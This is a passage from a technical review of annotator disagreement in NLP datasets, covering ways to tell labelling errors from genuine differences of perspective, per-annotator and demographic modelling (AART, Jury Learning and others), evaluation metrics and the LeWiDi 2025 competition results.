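| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Textual entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether a word refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |

Two people with identical views who answered as inconsistently as these workers would still disagree on about 26% of the offensive-language items. Different workers disagreed on about 32%. By this estimate, stable differences between people account for only about a fifth of the disagreement on offensive language and about a third on entailment, which researchers usually consider the more objective task. These shares are rough because there were only 16 workers. Abercrombie and colleagues also chose items that earlier annotators had disputed, so people may be more consistent on ordinary data.

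Abercrombie and colleagues proposed diagnosing the cause of disagreement by measuring whether annotators agree with each other and whether each agrees with their own earlier labels. If annotators disagree with each other but label consistently themselves, the labels probably reflect different perspectives. If they also contradict their own labels, the item is probably ambiguous or the annotation poor. To test this, two researchers sorted items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but the categories did not predict either kind of agreement (p = 0.26). This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the two researchers agreed poorly on the categories, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task.

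Asking annotators the same question twice is better at exposing slips than at identifying perspectives. C would pass this test, but so would someone who misunderstood the instructions in the same way both times, or a worker who clicked "not offensive" on everything. People can also change their minds for good reasons, and the changed answer then looks like carelessness.

### Asking for reasons

Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four people label 500 sentence pairs for natural language inference and write a one-sentence reason for every label, 1,933 reasons in all. At least a month later, the same four judged all the reasons, including their own, without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if no annotator who had chosen it still accepted any of their own reasons for it.

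Annotators stood by 89% of their reasons. Removing the rest raised a chance-corrected measure of agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, so some of the apparent variation had been error. Much of the variation remained, as pairs still had an average of 1.5 different labels, down from about 1.8.

One pair of sentences shows how hard this can be to judge. The first says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the text says cents, not dollars. That annotator later rejected this reason, so the label counts as an error, although two of the other three annotators found the reason acceptable. The annotator may have spotted a real mistake, since a lowest price doesn't rule out a high one. But the annotators saw everyone's reasons together, and someone with an unusual view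 might abandon it on seeing that nobody else shares it.

For C, a reason would help a great deal. "This is how my friends greet each other" is evidence about the post, whereas "I only looked for slurs" is evidence about how the annotator did the task. Reasons are less useful when people stand by bad ones, as when an annotator who approves of a racist post explains, and later reaffirms, why they consider it inoffensive. Collecting reasons is also slow. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, for just 500 pairs.

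### Looking for patterns across people

Random mistakes should not follow a pattern, so a builder can check whether the disagreement does. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides the variation in labels into four parts: the difficulty of the text, the annotator's general tendencies (such as strictness), the circumstances of the moment, and the annotator's stable reading of that particular text. The stable reading is closest to what perspectivists want to keep.

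Chew and colleagues used the judgments that Weber-Genzel and colleagues had collected to estimate how much each source affected whether a judge accepted a reason. The variance was 1.16 for the judge's general strictness, 0.94 for the sentence pair, 0.23 for the writer–judge combination, and 0.02 for the writer. They conclude that the annotators are better described as having individual truths than as approximating a shared one. Their own criterion gives this little support, since it requires the variance from writers and writer–judge combinations to be much larger than the variance from sentence pairs, and here it is about a quarter as large. About half of the total variance comes from strictness, which is a general habit of judging. In some of the 16 writer–judge combinations, people also judged their own reasons, which they may be inclined to accept.

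Another result from the same analysis is more persuasive. Annotators departed from the consensus far more often on ambiguous pairs than on other pairs, but they were less likely to withdraw their labels on the ambiguous ones (the odds were 0.68 times as high). If most of these departures had been slips, annotators should have withdrawn more of their labels on ambiguous pairs.

Patterns in which labels annotators confuse can also help to identify tired or inattentive work. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined sentiment labels for political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" throughout the project, which the paper attributes to indirect criticism that falls between the two. In later batches, confusion increased between all pairs of labels, which looks more like inattention.

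Some poor work follows a consistent pattern. The practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* mostly blamed good-faith errors on fatigue or on shortcuts, such as judging sentiment by keywords. Xu and Jurgens add that some workers choose labels strategically to maximize their pay. A worker who earns a few cents per post may flag every swearword and read no further. That habit is stable, affects a particular kind of text, and resembles the traditionalist's dislike of swearing. If low-paid workers come mostly from one country, the shortcut could even look like a national perspective. Chew and colleagues warn that annotators may agree because they share a shortcut or the same training, and recommend recording time on task and details of the session. A stronger test would be to assign pay and workload at random and check whether the supposed perspective changes with them.

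### A separate truth for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to remove careless labels without removing group differences. Their model is similar to MACE but replaces the single true label with one for each group of annotators. The chance that annotator j, from group k, gives label a to example i is:

Pr(a) = θⱼ × [a = Tᵢₖ] + (1 − θⱼ) × ξⱼ(a)

Tᵢₖ is the group's true label for the example, and the square bracket equals 1 if a = Tᵢₖ and 0 otherwise. Competence, θⱼ, is how often the annotator gives the group's answer on purpose. The rest of the time the annotator follows a personal habit, ξⱼ, which may happen to produce the same label. An annotator's competence depends on agreement with the group rather than with the entire pool of annotators.

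Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels on each of 500 items. Across a range of settings, NUTMEG's competence estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. However, the simulated annotators fit the model's assumption that everyone in a group holds the same opinion on every item. In real data, people from the same group often disagree, as the North Americans in D3CODE did. NUTMEG treats such disagreement as carelessness, so a dissenter within a group is in the same position as C was in the full pool.

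A difference of perspective is also harder to tell apart from a mistake when the group is small. If C is the only dialect speaker, nobody else's labels can show whether C is competent or careless. For a group that makes up 13% of the pool, only about 13% of random five-person panels would include two or more members. In the simulations, to recover a group's opinion 92% of the time, NUTMEG needed five labels per item when the group made up 30% of annotators and more than 15 when it made up 10%.

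Ivey and colleagues also trained models on real ratings from POPQUORN. They found that training on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than training on the individual labels, majority vote or MACE, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. They suggest that offensiveness ratings in this dataset don't vary systematically by group. Pei and Jurgens did find modest differences by race and age in the same ratings, but Ivey and colleagues reduced the five-point scale to two categories, which could have hidden these differences. Even where NUTMEG works, it can't distinguish a shared perspective from a shared misunderstanding, so if everyone in a group misreads an instruction, it treats the resulting labels as correct for that group.

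### What the guidelines asked for

Whether a label is a mistake also depends on what the dataset's builder asked annotators to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive guidelines, under which annotators give their own views, from prescriptive ones, under which they apply a single definition. Descriptive labels suit a researcher studying what people find hateful, while prescriptive labels suit a company that needs a filter to enforce its content policy.

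Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group was asked whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition.

| Guidelines | Average agreement | Chance-corrected agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
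|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Under descriptive guidelines, C's dissent is part of what the project set out to collect, and a builder who overrules it discards that data. Under prescriptive guidelines, either someone has misapplied the definition or the definition is unclear. The mistake may not be C's. If the guidelines say that dialect alone is never offensive, A and B have made four mistakes each, and majority vote has put all of them into the gold labels.

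Annotators given a short definition agreed with each other no more than annotators asked for their personal views, and disagreement within each group tended to occur on the same posts. A builder who supplies a brief definition and then treats disagreement as error may therefore be penalizing annotators for opinions that the instructions left them to use. Detailed guidelines remove most of that disagreement, whether or not their rules are good.

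Neither approach settles every case. Annotators who give their own views still misread posts and click the wrong button, so a descriptive project needs to repeat questions or ask for reasons to find those slips. Prescriptive guidelines always have gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgment. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts designed to reduce racial bias in hate speech labels only partly succeeded. Even with an explicit rule about dialect, A and B might still hear hostility in some of the friendly posts.

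## How can a model learn from many labels instead of one, and how is it scored?

Models are usually trained with one correct answer per text, so a builder who keeps every annotator's label needs a different design. Several designs learn from the individual labels without any description of the annotators. Some need an annotator ID, a code that identifies which annotator gave a label but contains no other information about the person. Most build on a text encoder, a language model such as BERT that turns a text into a list of numbers (768 of them in BERT's smaller version). Training adjusts the encoder and the layers on top of it to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels.

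### Training on soft labels

The smallest change is to replace the gold label in the loss with the soft label. If qᵢₖ is the share of annotators who gave text i the label k, and pᵢₖ is the probability the model gives that label, the loss is:

Loss = −Σᵢ Σₖ qᵢₖ log pᵢₖ

This is the cross-entropy between the annotators' shares and the model's probabilities. In ordinary training, q is 1 for the gold label and 0 for the others, so the model can always lower its loss by becoming more confident in the gold label. With a soft label, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the annotators' shares. For the sentences about the woman in a costume, which three annotators labelled neutral, one entailment and one contradiction, the two kinds of training favour different predictions:

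| Prediction (neutral, entailment, contradiction) | Loss with gold label | Loss with soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.85 |

A model can also learn the spread of votes without soft labels, by training on each label as a separate example. Adding up −log p over the five individual labels gives exactly five times the soft-label loss. The only difference is that texts with more labels count for more in training.

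*Perspectives in Play* (2025) compared soft-label training with majority vote on hate speech, abusive language, irony and stance (whether a text supports or opposes something). The soft-label models matched the annotators' label distributions more closely and also had higher F1 scores. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. The soft-label models were less confident on irony and stance. Lower confidence is appropriate where annotators disagree, though the paper presents it as a drawback.

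Soft labels work for any number of annotators because the model receives no information about who voted. For the same reason, the model makes the same prediction for every annotator. It could learn that one annotator in three finds friendly posts in dialect inoffensive, but it couldn't predict that C will be the one who does.

### One output layer per annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave each annotator a separate output layer on top of a shared encoder. Each layer turns the encoder's 768 numbers into that annotator's probability for each label. The loss is:

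Loss = −Σᵢ Σⱼ log pⱼ(yᵢⱼ | xᵢ)

Here yᵢⱼ is the label that annotator j gave to text xᵢ, and pⱼ is the prediction from j's own layer. The inner sum covers only the annotators who labelled the text, so missing labels have no effect. Each label updates its annotator's layer and the shared encoder, so the encoder learns from all annotators.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts for hate speech, averaging about 4,800 posts each. The model predicted all 18 votes and took the majority, which matched the real majority label better (F1 of 59.5) than a model trained on majority labels did (57.3). They suggest that majority labels are less consistent than each person's own labels, because two posts with the same phrase can get opposite majority labels if different people judge them. Sharing the encoder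 was important, since 18 separate models scored only 53.5 and took about seven times as long to train.

The predicted votes also indicate which posts divide people, but a simpler model that predicted the amount of disagreement directly from the text did about as well. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the real disagreement. A builder who only wants to find contested posts therefore does not need a layer for each annotator.

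The design works less well when people label few texts. For a choice between two labels, each person's layer has 1,538 numbers to learn (768 × 2 weights and two constants). That is manageable with 4,800 labels per person, but many crowdsourced datasets have fewer than 100 per person. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had this problem with a set of Reddit comments that 82 annotators had labelled for emotions. Some annotators had no positive examples of a given emotion in the training data, so their layers could learn only to answer "no". The model beat majority-vote training on two of six emotions. When the researchers removed the 29 annotators with the fewest labels, it beat majority-vote training on four, though most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

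Removing annotators is a poor solution if the aim is to preserve minority views. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues instead propose grouping annotators who tend to agree and training one layer per group. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) tested a version of this, which outperformed both majority vote and separate models for each annotator. Grouping gives each layer more labels, but an annotator who agrees with nobody still has to share a layer with others.

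### A learned vector per annotator

Another way to save on parameters is to give each annotator a vector, a short list of learned numbers, and let everyone share the output layer. In a design called AART, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, add the annotator's vector f(aⱼ) to the encoder's vector for the text, e(xᵢ). The loss has three parts:

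Loss = −Σᵢ Σⱼ log p(yᵢⱼ | e(xᵢ) + f(aⱼ)) + λ Σⱼ ‖f(aⱼ)‖ + α Σ C(j, m)

The first part is the usual error on individual labels. The second penalizes long vectors, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. An annotator with only a few labels will keep a vector close to zero, so the model's prediction for that person stays close to its prediction for the text alone. The third part applies to pairs of annotators, j and m, who gave the same label to a text:

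C(j, m) = −log [ s(j, m) / (s(j, m) + Σₙ s(j, n)) ]

Here s(j, m) = exp(−‖f(aⱼ) − f(aₘ)‖² / τ), where τ is a constant, and s(j, m) is larger when the two vectors are closer. The sum over n covers annotators who gave a different label from j. Training therefore moves the vectors of annotators who agree closer together and moves the vectors of those who disagree further apart, which helps position the vector of an annotator who has labelled few texts.

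Mokhberian and colleagues compared the designs on MultiDomain Agreement, a set of 9,814 tweets about Black Lives Matter, the 2020 US election and Covid-19. Its 819 annotators each gave about 60 labels on average.

| Model | F1 averaged over annotators | F1 over all labels together |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority vote | 66.8 | 72.0 |
| One output layer per annotator | 61.9 | 74.2 |
| AART | 69.7 | 77.4 |

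Separate layers beat majority vote when all labels count equally, but do worse when all annotators count equally. When labels count equally, the people who labelled the most tweets dominate the score, and their layers had enough data. The weak layers of everyone else only become visible when annotators count equally.

If AART's output layer is linear, as the paper's description suggests, adding an annotator's vector shifts each label's score by the same amount on every text. The model can then represent an annotator who is stricter or more lenient overall, but not one like C, who differs from the others only on posts in dialect.

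Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, add the vector before the encoder processes the text, with a weight that depends on both the text and the annotator, so the annotator's influence can vary from text to text. They also add a second vector that summarizes which labels the annotator chose for other texts. They train with only the first part of the loss above.

Their largest pool had 1,481 annotators, who each gave 41 sentiment labels on average. A BERT model given only the text predicted 47.1% of individual labels correctly, and adding both vectors raised this to 64.6%. The best combination of vectors added about 4 to 7 percentage points on three other datasets with many annotators, but less than 2 on MultiDomain Agreement. Simply writing the annotator's ID next to the text made predictions worse than leaving it out.

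Most of the gain on sentiment seems to come from how people use the scale. The model reached 62.9% with only the summary of past labels, which mainly reflects how often someone chooses each answer. A person who rarely picks the extremes is easier to predict once the model has that information, whatever they think of a particular text.

More recent designs change the encoder for each annotator. A common, efficient way to adapt a language model is to keep its weights W fixed and train a small addition, called an adapter, so that each layer uses W + BA, where A and B are narrow matrices. Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025), in *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*, calculate that each person's adapter would need about 660,000 parameters. Adapters for 819 people would need about 540 million, more than four times the size of the model they were adapting. They instead train one small network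 that produces each adapter from an annotator's ID. Training still minimizes the error on individual labels, but it adjusts only 5.6 million parameters, compared with about 125 million for AART.

On MultiDomain Agreement, the generated adapters did slightly better than AART, with an average F1 per annotator of 70.2 against 69.7. On a set of ironic posts, they scored 53.2, worse than both AART (59.7) and majority-vote training (58.6). They also run at about a sixteenth of the speed of an ordinary classifier.

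### A person with no labels

A soft-label model makes the same prediction for a new annotator as for everyone else. The other designs have no trained layer, vector or adapter for that person. A model with separate output layers can still take a vote among the known annotators, and in AART a vector of zeros would be a sensible default.

Deng and colleagues tested their vectors on new annotators by training on 70% of the annotators and predicting the labels of the rest. The large gains for known annotators disappeared. On sentiment, accuracy fell from 43.9% with the text alone to 37.9% with both vectors added. On the four other datasets, adding vectors usually lowered accuracy by about a point or less. They accurately describe most of these losses as minimal, but a builder would still do better to use the text alone for new annotators.

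For a new annotator, Ignatev and colleagues suggest using either the unadapted model or the adapter of the most similar known annotator. Finding a similar annotator requires some information about the new one, which is one reason researchers also build models that use demographics.

### Accuracy and cross-entropy

Suppose three of five annotators call a comment offensive, and a model predicts all five votes correctly. If the gold label is the majority vote, two of those predictions count as errors. A model that predicts "offensive" for everyone gets a perfect score, although it is wrong about two people. Accuracy also doesn't measure how close a model's probabilities are to the annotators' split. A model that puts the chance of "offensive" at 0.99 is scored as correct and one that puts it at 0.49 is scored as wrong, although 0.49 is much closer to the 0.6 share of annotators who chose that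 label.

Cross-entropy can be used as a score as well as a loss, and it takes these probabilities into account. A score near zero means that two distributions are similar, as *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) notes, but a high score need not mean that they differ. If annotators split evenly between two labels, even a perfect prediction scores 0.69. A model that gives only a 0.7 probability to a unanimous answer scores 0.36, which looks better. Scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare. Models can still be compared on the same data, because the annotators' disagreement adds the same amount to every model's score.

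Xu and Jurgens cite work showing that cross-entropy may also lack symmetry and fail to penalize errors fairly, which can affect comparisons between models. For example, if annotators split 50–50 and a model predicts 90–10, its penalty above the best possible score is 0.51. If they split 90–10 and the model predicts 50–50, the penalty is 0.37, though the prediction is off by 40 percentage points in both cases.

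*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out that cross-entropy also penalizes confident errors heavily. If one annotator in five chooses a label to which the model gave a probability of 0.001, that vote adds 1.38 to the score, even if the annotator chose it carelessly. A developer may want to penalize overconfidence heavily, but in noisy data a few careless labels could decide which model ranks first.

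On a rating scale, cross-entropy doesn't account for how far a prediction is from the right answer. If all annotators rate a comment 5, a model that gives 5 a probability of 0.1 gets the same score whether it puts the other 0.9 on 4 or on 1.

### Earth mover's distance

Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, corrects this last fault. It measures how much probability must move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. On a scale with K points, the formula is:

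EMD = Σₖ |Pₖ − Qₖ|, for k from 1 to K − 1

Pₖ and Qₖ are the shares of each distribution at or below point k. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) converts the distance into a similarity score, 1 − EMD / (K − 1), which runs from 0 to 1. Its example is a Reddit comment attacking politicians who legislate about women's bodies. Four men and four women rated the comment from A (not offensive at all) to E (very offensive).

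| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of men | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of women | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of men at this point or below | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of women at this point or below | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

If A counts as 0 and E as 1, with equal steps between, both groups have a mean of 0.375. But the differences in the last row add up to a distance of 1.0, so the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Moving the men's ratings to match the other group's gives the same distance. Moving the two men at B one step to A adds 0.5 (half the group times one step), and moving one man at C two steps to E adds another 0.5 (a quarter of the group times two steps).

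The example shows that two groups can have equal means and different distributions, but it isn't evidence that gender matters for this comment. Of the 70 ways to divide these eight ratings into two groups of four, 46 give a distance of 1.0 or more. With so few raters, a random division would usually produce a distance at least this large.

A model can also reach a similarity of 0.75 while ignoring the comment. If it gave each of the five answers a probability of 0.2 every time, its similarity would be 0.775 with the men and 0.85 with the women. Occhipinti and colleagues acknowledge that spread-out predictions tend to score well against spread-out ratings, so they also check whether the model's most likely answer is the group's most common one. For a choice between two labels, *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* warns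 that a model can do well on contested texts by predicting about 0.5 for every text, and adds a test of whether the model can tell contested texts from those on which annotators agree.

Scoring by distance can also favour a model that predicts that nobody holds a minority view. The simplest measure, Manhattan distance, adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares, and with two labels it is always twice the earth mover's distance. Suppose 10% of all annotators would call a comment offensive, and a project collects five votes. In 59% of such panels, nobody votes "offensive". A correct prediction of 10% will be off from the observed share by 0.118 on average, while a prediction of 0% will be off by only 0.100 and so get the better score.

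Cross-entropy avoids this fault because its average is lowest when the model predicts the true 10%. The same is true of the soft Brier score, which *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) defines as the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed shares. The Brier score also avoids cross-entropy's extreme penalties but ignores the order of a rating scale.

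### The LeWiDi 2025 competition

The organizers of LeWiDi (Learning with Disagreements), a public competition, used cross-entropy in earlier editions but replaced it with distances in 2025. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report the results of 15 teams on four datasets:

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Texts | Annotators | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
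| CSC | Sarcasm in replies to described situations | 7,036 | 872 | 1 to 6 |
| MP | Irony in online replies, in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 | ironic or not |
| Par | Whether two questions are paraphrases | 500 | 4 | −5 to 5 |
| VEN | Natural language inference | 500 | 4 | entailment, neutral, contradiction |

VEN contains the first-round labels from VariErr NLI, in which annotators could choose more than one label.

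Teams could predict the soft label for each text, the label from each annotator, or both. The organizers scored soft labels by earth mover's distance on the two rating-scale datasets (CSC and Par) and by Manhattan distance on MP and VEN. They scored individual labels on CSC and Par by the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings, as a fraction of the scale's length, and on MP and VEN by the error rate. Lower scores are better. The baseline below gives every text the most common distribution or label in the training data.

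| Dataset | Best system | Soft labels: best | Soft labels: baseline | Individual labels: best | Individual labels: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| MP | Opt-ICL | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Par | twinhter | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| VEN | twinhter | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

Opt-ICL, which came first overall, is a large language model with an annotator's earlier labels in its prompt. The twinhter team trained a BERT model on pairs of texts and annotators. The three leading systems on Par and VEN also used annotators' written reasons for their labels. A written reason can reveal the label, so the large improvements on these datasets may not carry over to data without reasons.

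The gains on irony were much smaller. Opt-ICL predicted 71.1% of individual labels correctly, against 68.4% for the baseline, and no other system was significantly better than the baseline. Some error is unavoidable, since annotators often change their answers when they label an item again. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators made MP difficult. But CSC had more annotators, with only about 37 labels each compared with 186 on MP, and four systems beat the baseline there. CSC's six-point scale is a more likely reason for the difference, since a model can improve its predictions by learning who tends to give high or low ratings, as in the sentiment data.

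The baselines were deliberately simple, and neither used the text. The scores therefore can't show how much of a system's advantage came from using the text and how much from modelling the annotators. A model trained on the same labels without annotator IDs would have been a more informative comparison.

Rankings also depended on the kind of prediction. On MP, the most-common-label baseline came eighth on soft labels but tied for second on individual labels. The system in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (Ruiz, Peng and colleagues, 2025) beat this baseline on soft labels (0.466 against 0.518) but got 41% of individual labels wrong, compared with the baseline's 32%.

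Predicting each annotator's label and reproducing the spread of votes can conflict when a model can't tell annotators apart. Suppose it correctly estimates that 30% of annotators will find a reply ironic, but can't predict which ones. Predicting "not ironic" for everyone gets 70% of the labels right, but makes the annotators look unanimous. Assigning "ironic" to a random 30% reproduces the spread of votes, but gets only 58% of the labels right on average. Ignatev and colleagues found something similar for irony. Their adapters predicted individual labels less well than AART but tracked the amount of disagreement better (a correlation of 0.28, against 0.20).

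A team can also tailor its training to the metric. PromotionGo used a loss based on Manhattan distance and tied for first on MP's soft labels. Since most of these texts have only about five votes, training with this loss may also lead a model to leave out small minorities.

*NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2025) compared five annotator models on the competition's data under the same settings. The models' ranking depended on the metric, and no model ranked first on all four datasets under any single metric. Before choosing a metric, a builder therefore has to decide whether the application needs the spread of opinion or the views of particular people.

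In LeWiDi 2025, every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for new people, who would make up most of a real platform's users.

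## How is a model conditioned on annotator characteristics?

A builder may know an annotator's age, race or education even when the annotator has no earlier labels. Demographic conditioning gives the model such attributes. The builder can write them out as a sentence next to the text, learn a vector for each group, or use them to help choose which parts of the network process the text.

Researchers have tried all of these on a dataset of toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues published in 2021. Its 17,280 annotators, all in the United States, rated 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Each comment has five ratings, and most annotators rated 20 comments. The annotators also stated their gender, race, education, politics and age, whether they were parents, and how important religion was to them. If a rating of 1 or more counts as "toxic", two annotators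 who rated the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time.

### Jury Learning

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a classifier that lets its user choose whose judgments it predicts. The user specifies the composition of a jury, such as six women and six men, and the classifier predicts how annotators with those attributes would rate a comment.

Each prediction combines three vectors. The first represents the text and comes from BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets. Each group also has a vector of 32 numbers, learned from the ratings of all its members. Each annotator has a vector of the same length, which lets the model learn how that person differs from their groups.

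The system joins these vectors into one long vector, x₀, and passes it through a network designed for recommender systems, such as those that predict which films a customer will like. Some of its layers, called cross layers, compute:

x′ = x₀ ⊙ (Wx + b) + x

Here x is the output of the previous layer, W and b are learned, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The multiplication lets an annotator's effect depend on the text. Cross layers could therefore represent someone like C, the dialect speaker in the earlier example, which AART probably cannot do because it only uses addition.

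Suppose a moderator wants six women and six men to judge a comment about sexual harassment. The system draws this jury at random from the dataset's annotators and predicts each juror's rating. If the women's predicted ratings average 1.5 and the men's average 0.7, the verdict is the mean of all twelve, 1.1, which counts as toxic because it is at least 1. A different draw might average 0.95, so the system repeats the process with 100 juries and reports the median verdict and how many juries reached each decision.

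The verdict depends on how the moderator fills the seats. With the same group averages, five women and seven men would give 1.03, and four women and eight men would give 0.97, so the comment would pass. The system can search for the smallest change that reverses a verdict, measured as the sum of the squared changes in each group's number of seats.

Taking the median of many juries protects the verdict from a few badly predicted annotators, but not from an error in how the model interprets the comment, because that error affects every juror.

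### How accurate are the predicted jurors?

Gordon and colleagues tested Jury Learning on 5,000 comments that were not in the training data. They measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between a predicted rating and the real one. A standard classifier, which makes the same prediction for everybody, had an error of 0.90. A version with group vectors but no individual vectors had an error of 0.81, and the full model had an error of 0.61.

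| Annotators | Number in the test data | Error of standard classifier | Error of Jury Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 817 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1,774 | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 424 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 9,087 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The standard classifier was much less accurate for Black annotators than for any other racial group. Jury Learning reduced prediction error the most for Black annotators, and the gap between the best and worst predicted groups fell from 0.29 to 0.08.

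Group vectors account for 0.09 of the total improvement, and adding individual vectors accounts for the other 0.20. An annotator's own vector can also encode what they share with their group, so these figures don't show whether the group vectors contribute anything once the model can identify individuals.

Accuracy was only one reason for modelling individuals. A model that gives each group a single opinion risks the ecological fallacy, which is inferring an individual's behaviour from their group's average. It would also make juries look more united than they are, because it would predict the same rating from six jurors with identical attributes. With individual vectors, those jurors can disagree, and Gordon and colleagues show the user where each juror falls within their group's range.

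The test of whole juries used 550 comments, each rated by ten annotators. The model's error on the average of the ten ratings was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. If the errors on individual jurors were independent, averaging ten jurors would reduce the individual error of 0.61 to about 0.2. The observed 0.27 suggests that some of the error is common to the jurors, as it would be if the model got the comment's meaning wrong.

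These ten-person juries consisted of whoever had happened to rate the comment, rather than people chosen by attribute, so this doesn't directly test whether a jury of, say, six Black women would reach the predicted verdict. A separate, more direct check used individual annotators drawn to fit juries that content moderators had designed. The error for these annotators was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier.

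### Predicting the ratings of the group a comment targets

A Jury Learning user has to know which group a comment concerns before choosing a suitable jury. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) automated this choice in *When the Majority is Wrong*. They argue that members of a group are usually well placed to judge whether a comment harms that group, but may be a small minority of the annotators.

One of the two parts of their system is a GPT-2 language model that lists the groups a new comment targets. It was fine-tuned on posts for which annotators had named the target group. The system converts variants such as "Latinx folks" to a standard name, then searches the annotators' descriptions for that name to find members of the group.

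The other part predicts how a given annotator would rate the comment. It takes the comment and sentences about the annotator, such as "The reader is a 55-64 year old white female". Other sentences give the annotator's answers to a short survey about their use of social media, whether they had seen or been the target of toxic comments, and whether they thought such comments were a problem. Fleisig and colleagues wrote these details as sentences so that the model could draw on what it had already learned about different groups' experiences, though what it had learned may include stereotypes.

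They trained this part on Kumar and colleagues' ratings, treating each annotator's rating as a separate example, and compared different kinds of information about the annotator:

| Information given to the model | Error on individual ratings | Error on the variance among a comment's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| Text and annotator ID | 0.92 | 1.11 |
| Text and demographics | 0.79 | 1.01 |
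| Text and survey answers | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Text, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Text, demographics, survey answers and ID | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Survey answers helped as much as demographics, and the two together helped more than either alone. One reason may be that a full profile nearly identifies a person. Fewer than 9% of distinct profiles belonged to more than one annotator, so the model may have learned some individuals' habits as well as what similar people have in common. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that such detailed profiles are also a privacy risk.

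Adding an annotator ID to the text made predictions worse, while a vector for each annotator greatly improved Jury Learning. This is probably because the two models represent the same information differently. A language model has no prior associations with an arbitrary code and would have to learn its meaning from about 20 ratings. When both models used the same demographic attributes and no IDs, describing the attributes in sentences worked better, with an error of 0.77 compared with 0.81 for Jury Learning's group vectors.

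Fleisig and colleagues also trained models on one attribute at a time. The annotator's opinion on whether toxic comments are a problem gave the lowest error (0.87), followed by race (0.88). Combining these two with the kinds of social media the annotator used lowered the error to 0.79, the same as with the full set of demographics, so a builder could ask annotators far fewer personal questions.

But nine of the eleven single-attribute models did worse than the model given only the text, with errors of up to 1.0. A model should be able to ignore a sentence that doesn't help, so the higher errors probably come more from unstable training than from the attributes. If training alone can change the error by 0.12, the gain of 0.09 from demographics is less certain than it looks. The gain of 0.19 from demographics and survey answers together is more convincing.

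The complete system predicted individual ratings by annotators from the group a comment targeted with an error of 0.73, compared with 0.89 for the text-only baseline. On comments that these annotators found at least slightly offensive on average, the error fell from 0.96 to 0.80. This matters for moderation because a text-only model may miss comments that offend mainly the people they are about.

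The system was weak at identifying which groups a comment targeted. When Fleisig and colleagues checked 100 comments by hand, it had listed exactly the right groups for 58 and at least one right group for 81. The groups it missed were most often racial. Comments that set two groups against each other are also difficult, because the system treats everyone in either group as a single set of targets.

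Accuracy also varied widely between annotators, with an error of 0.37 for conservatives and 1.24 for liberals. Conservatives may have given more ratings of 0, which are easy to predict, so a low error doesn't necessarily mean the model has captured a group's perspective.

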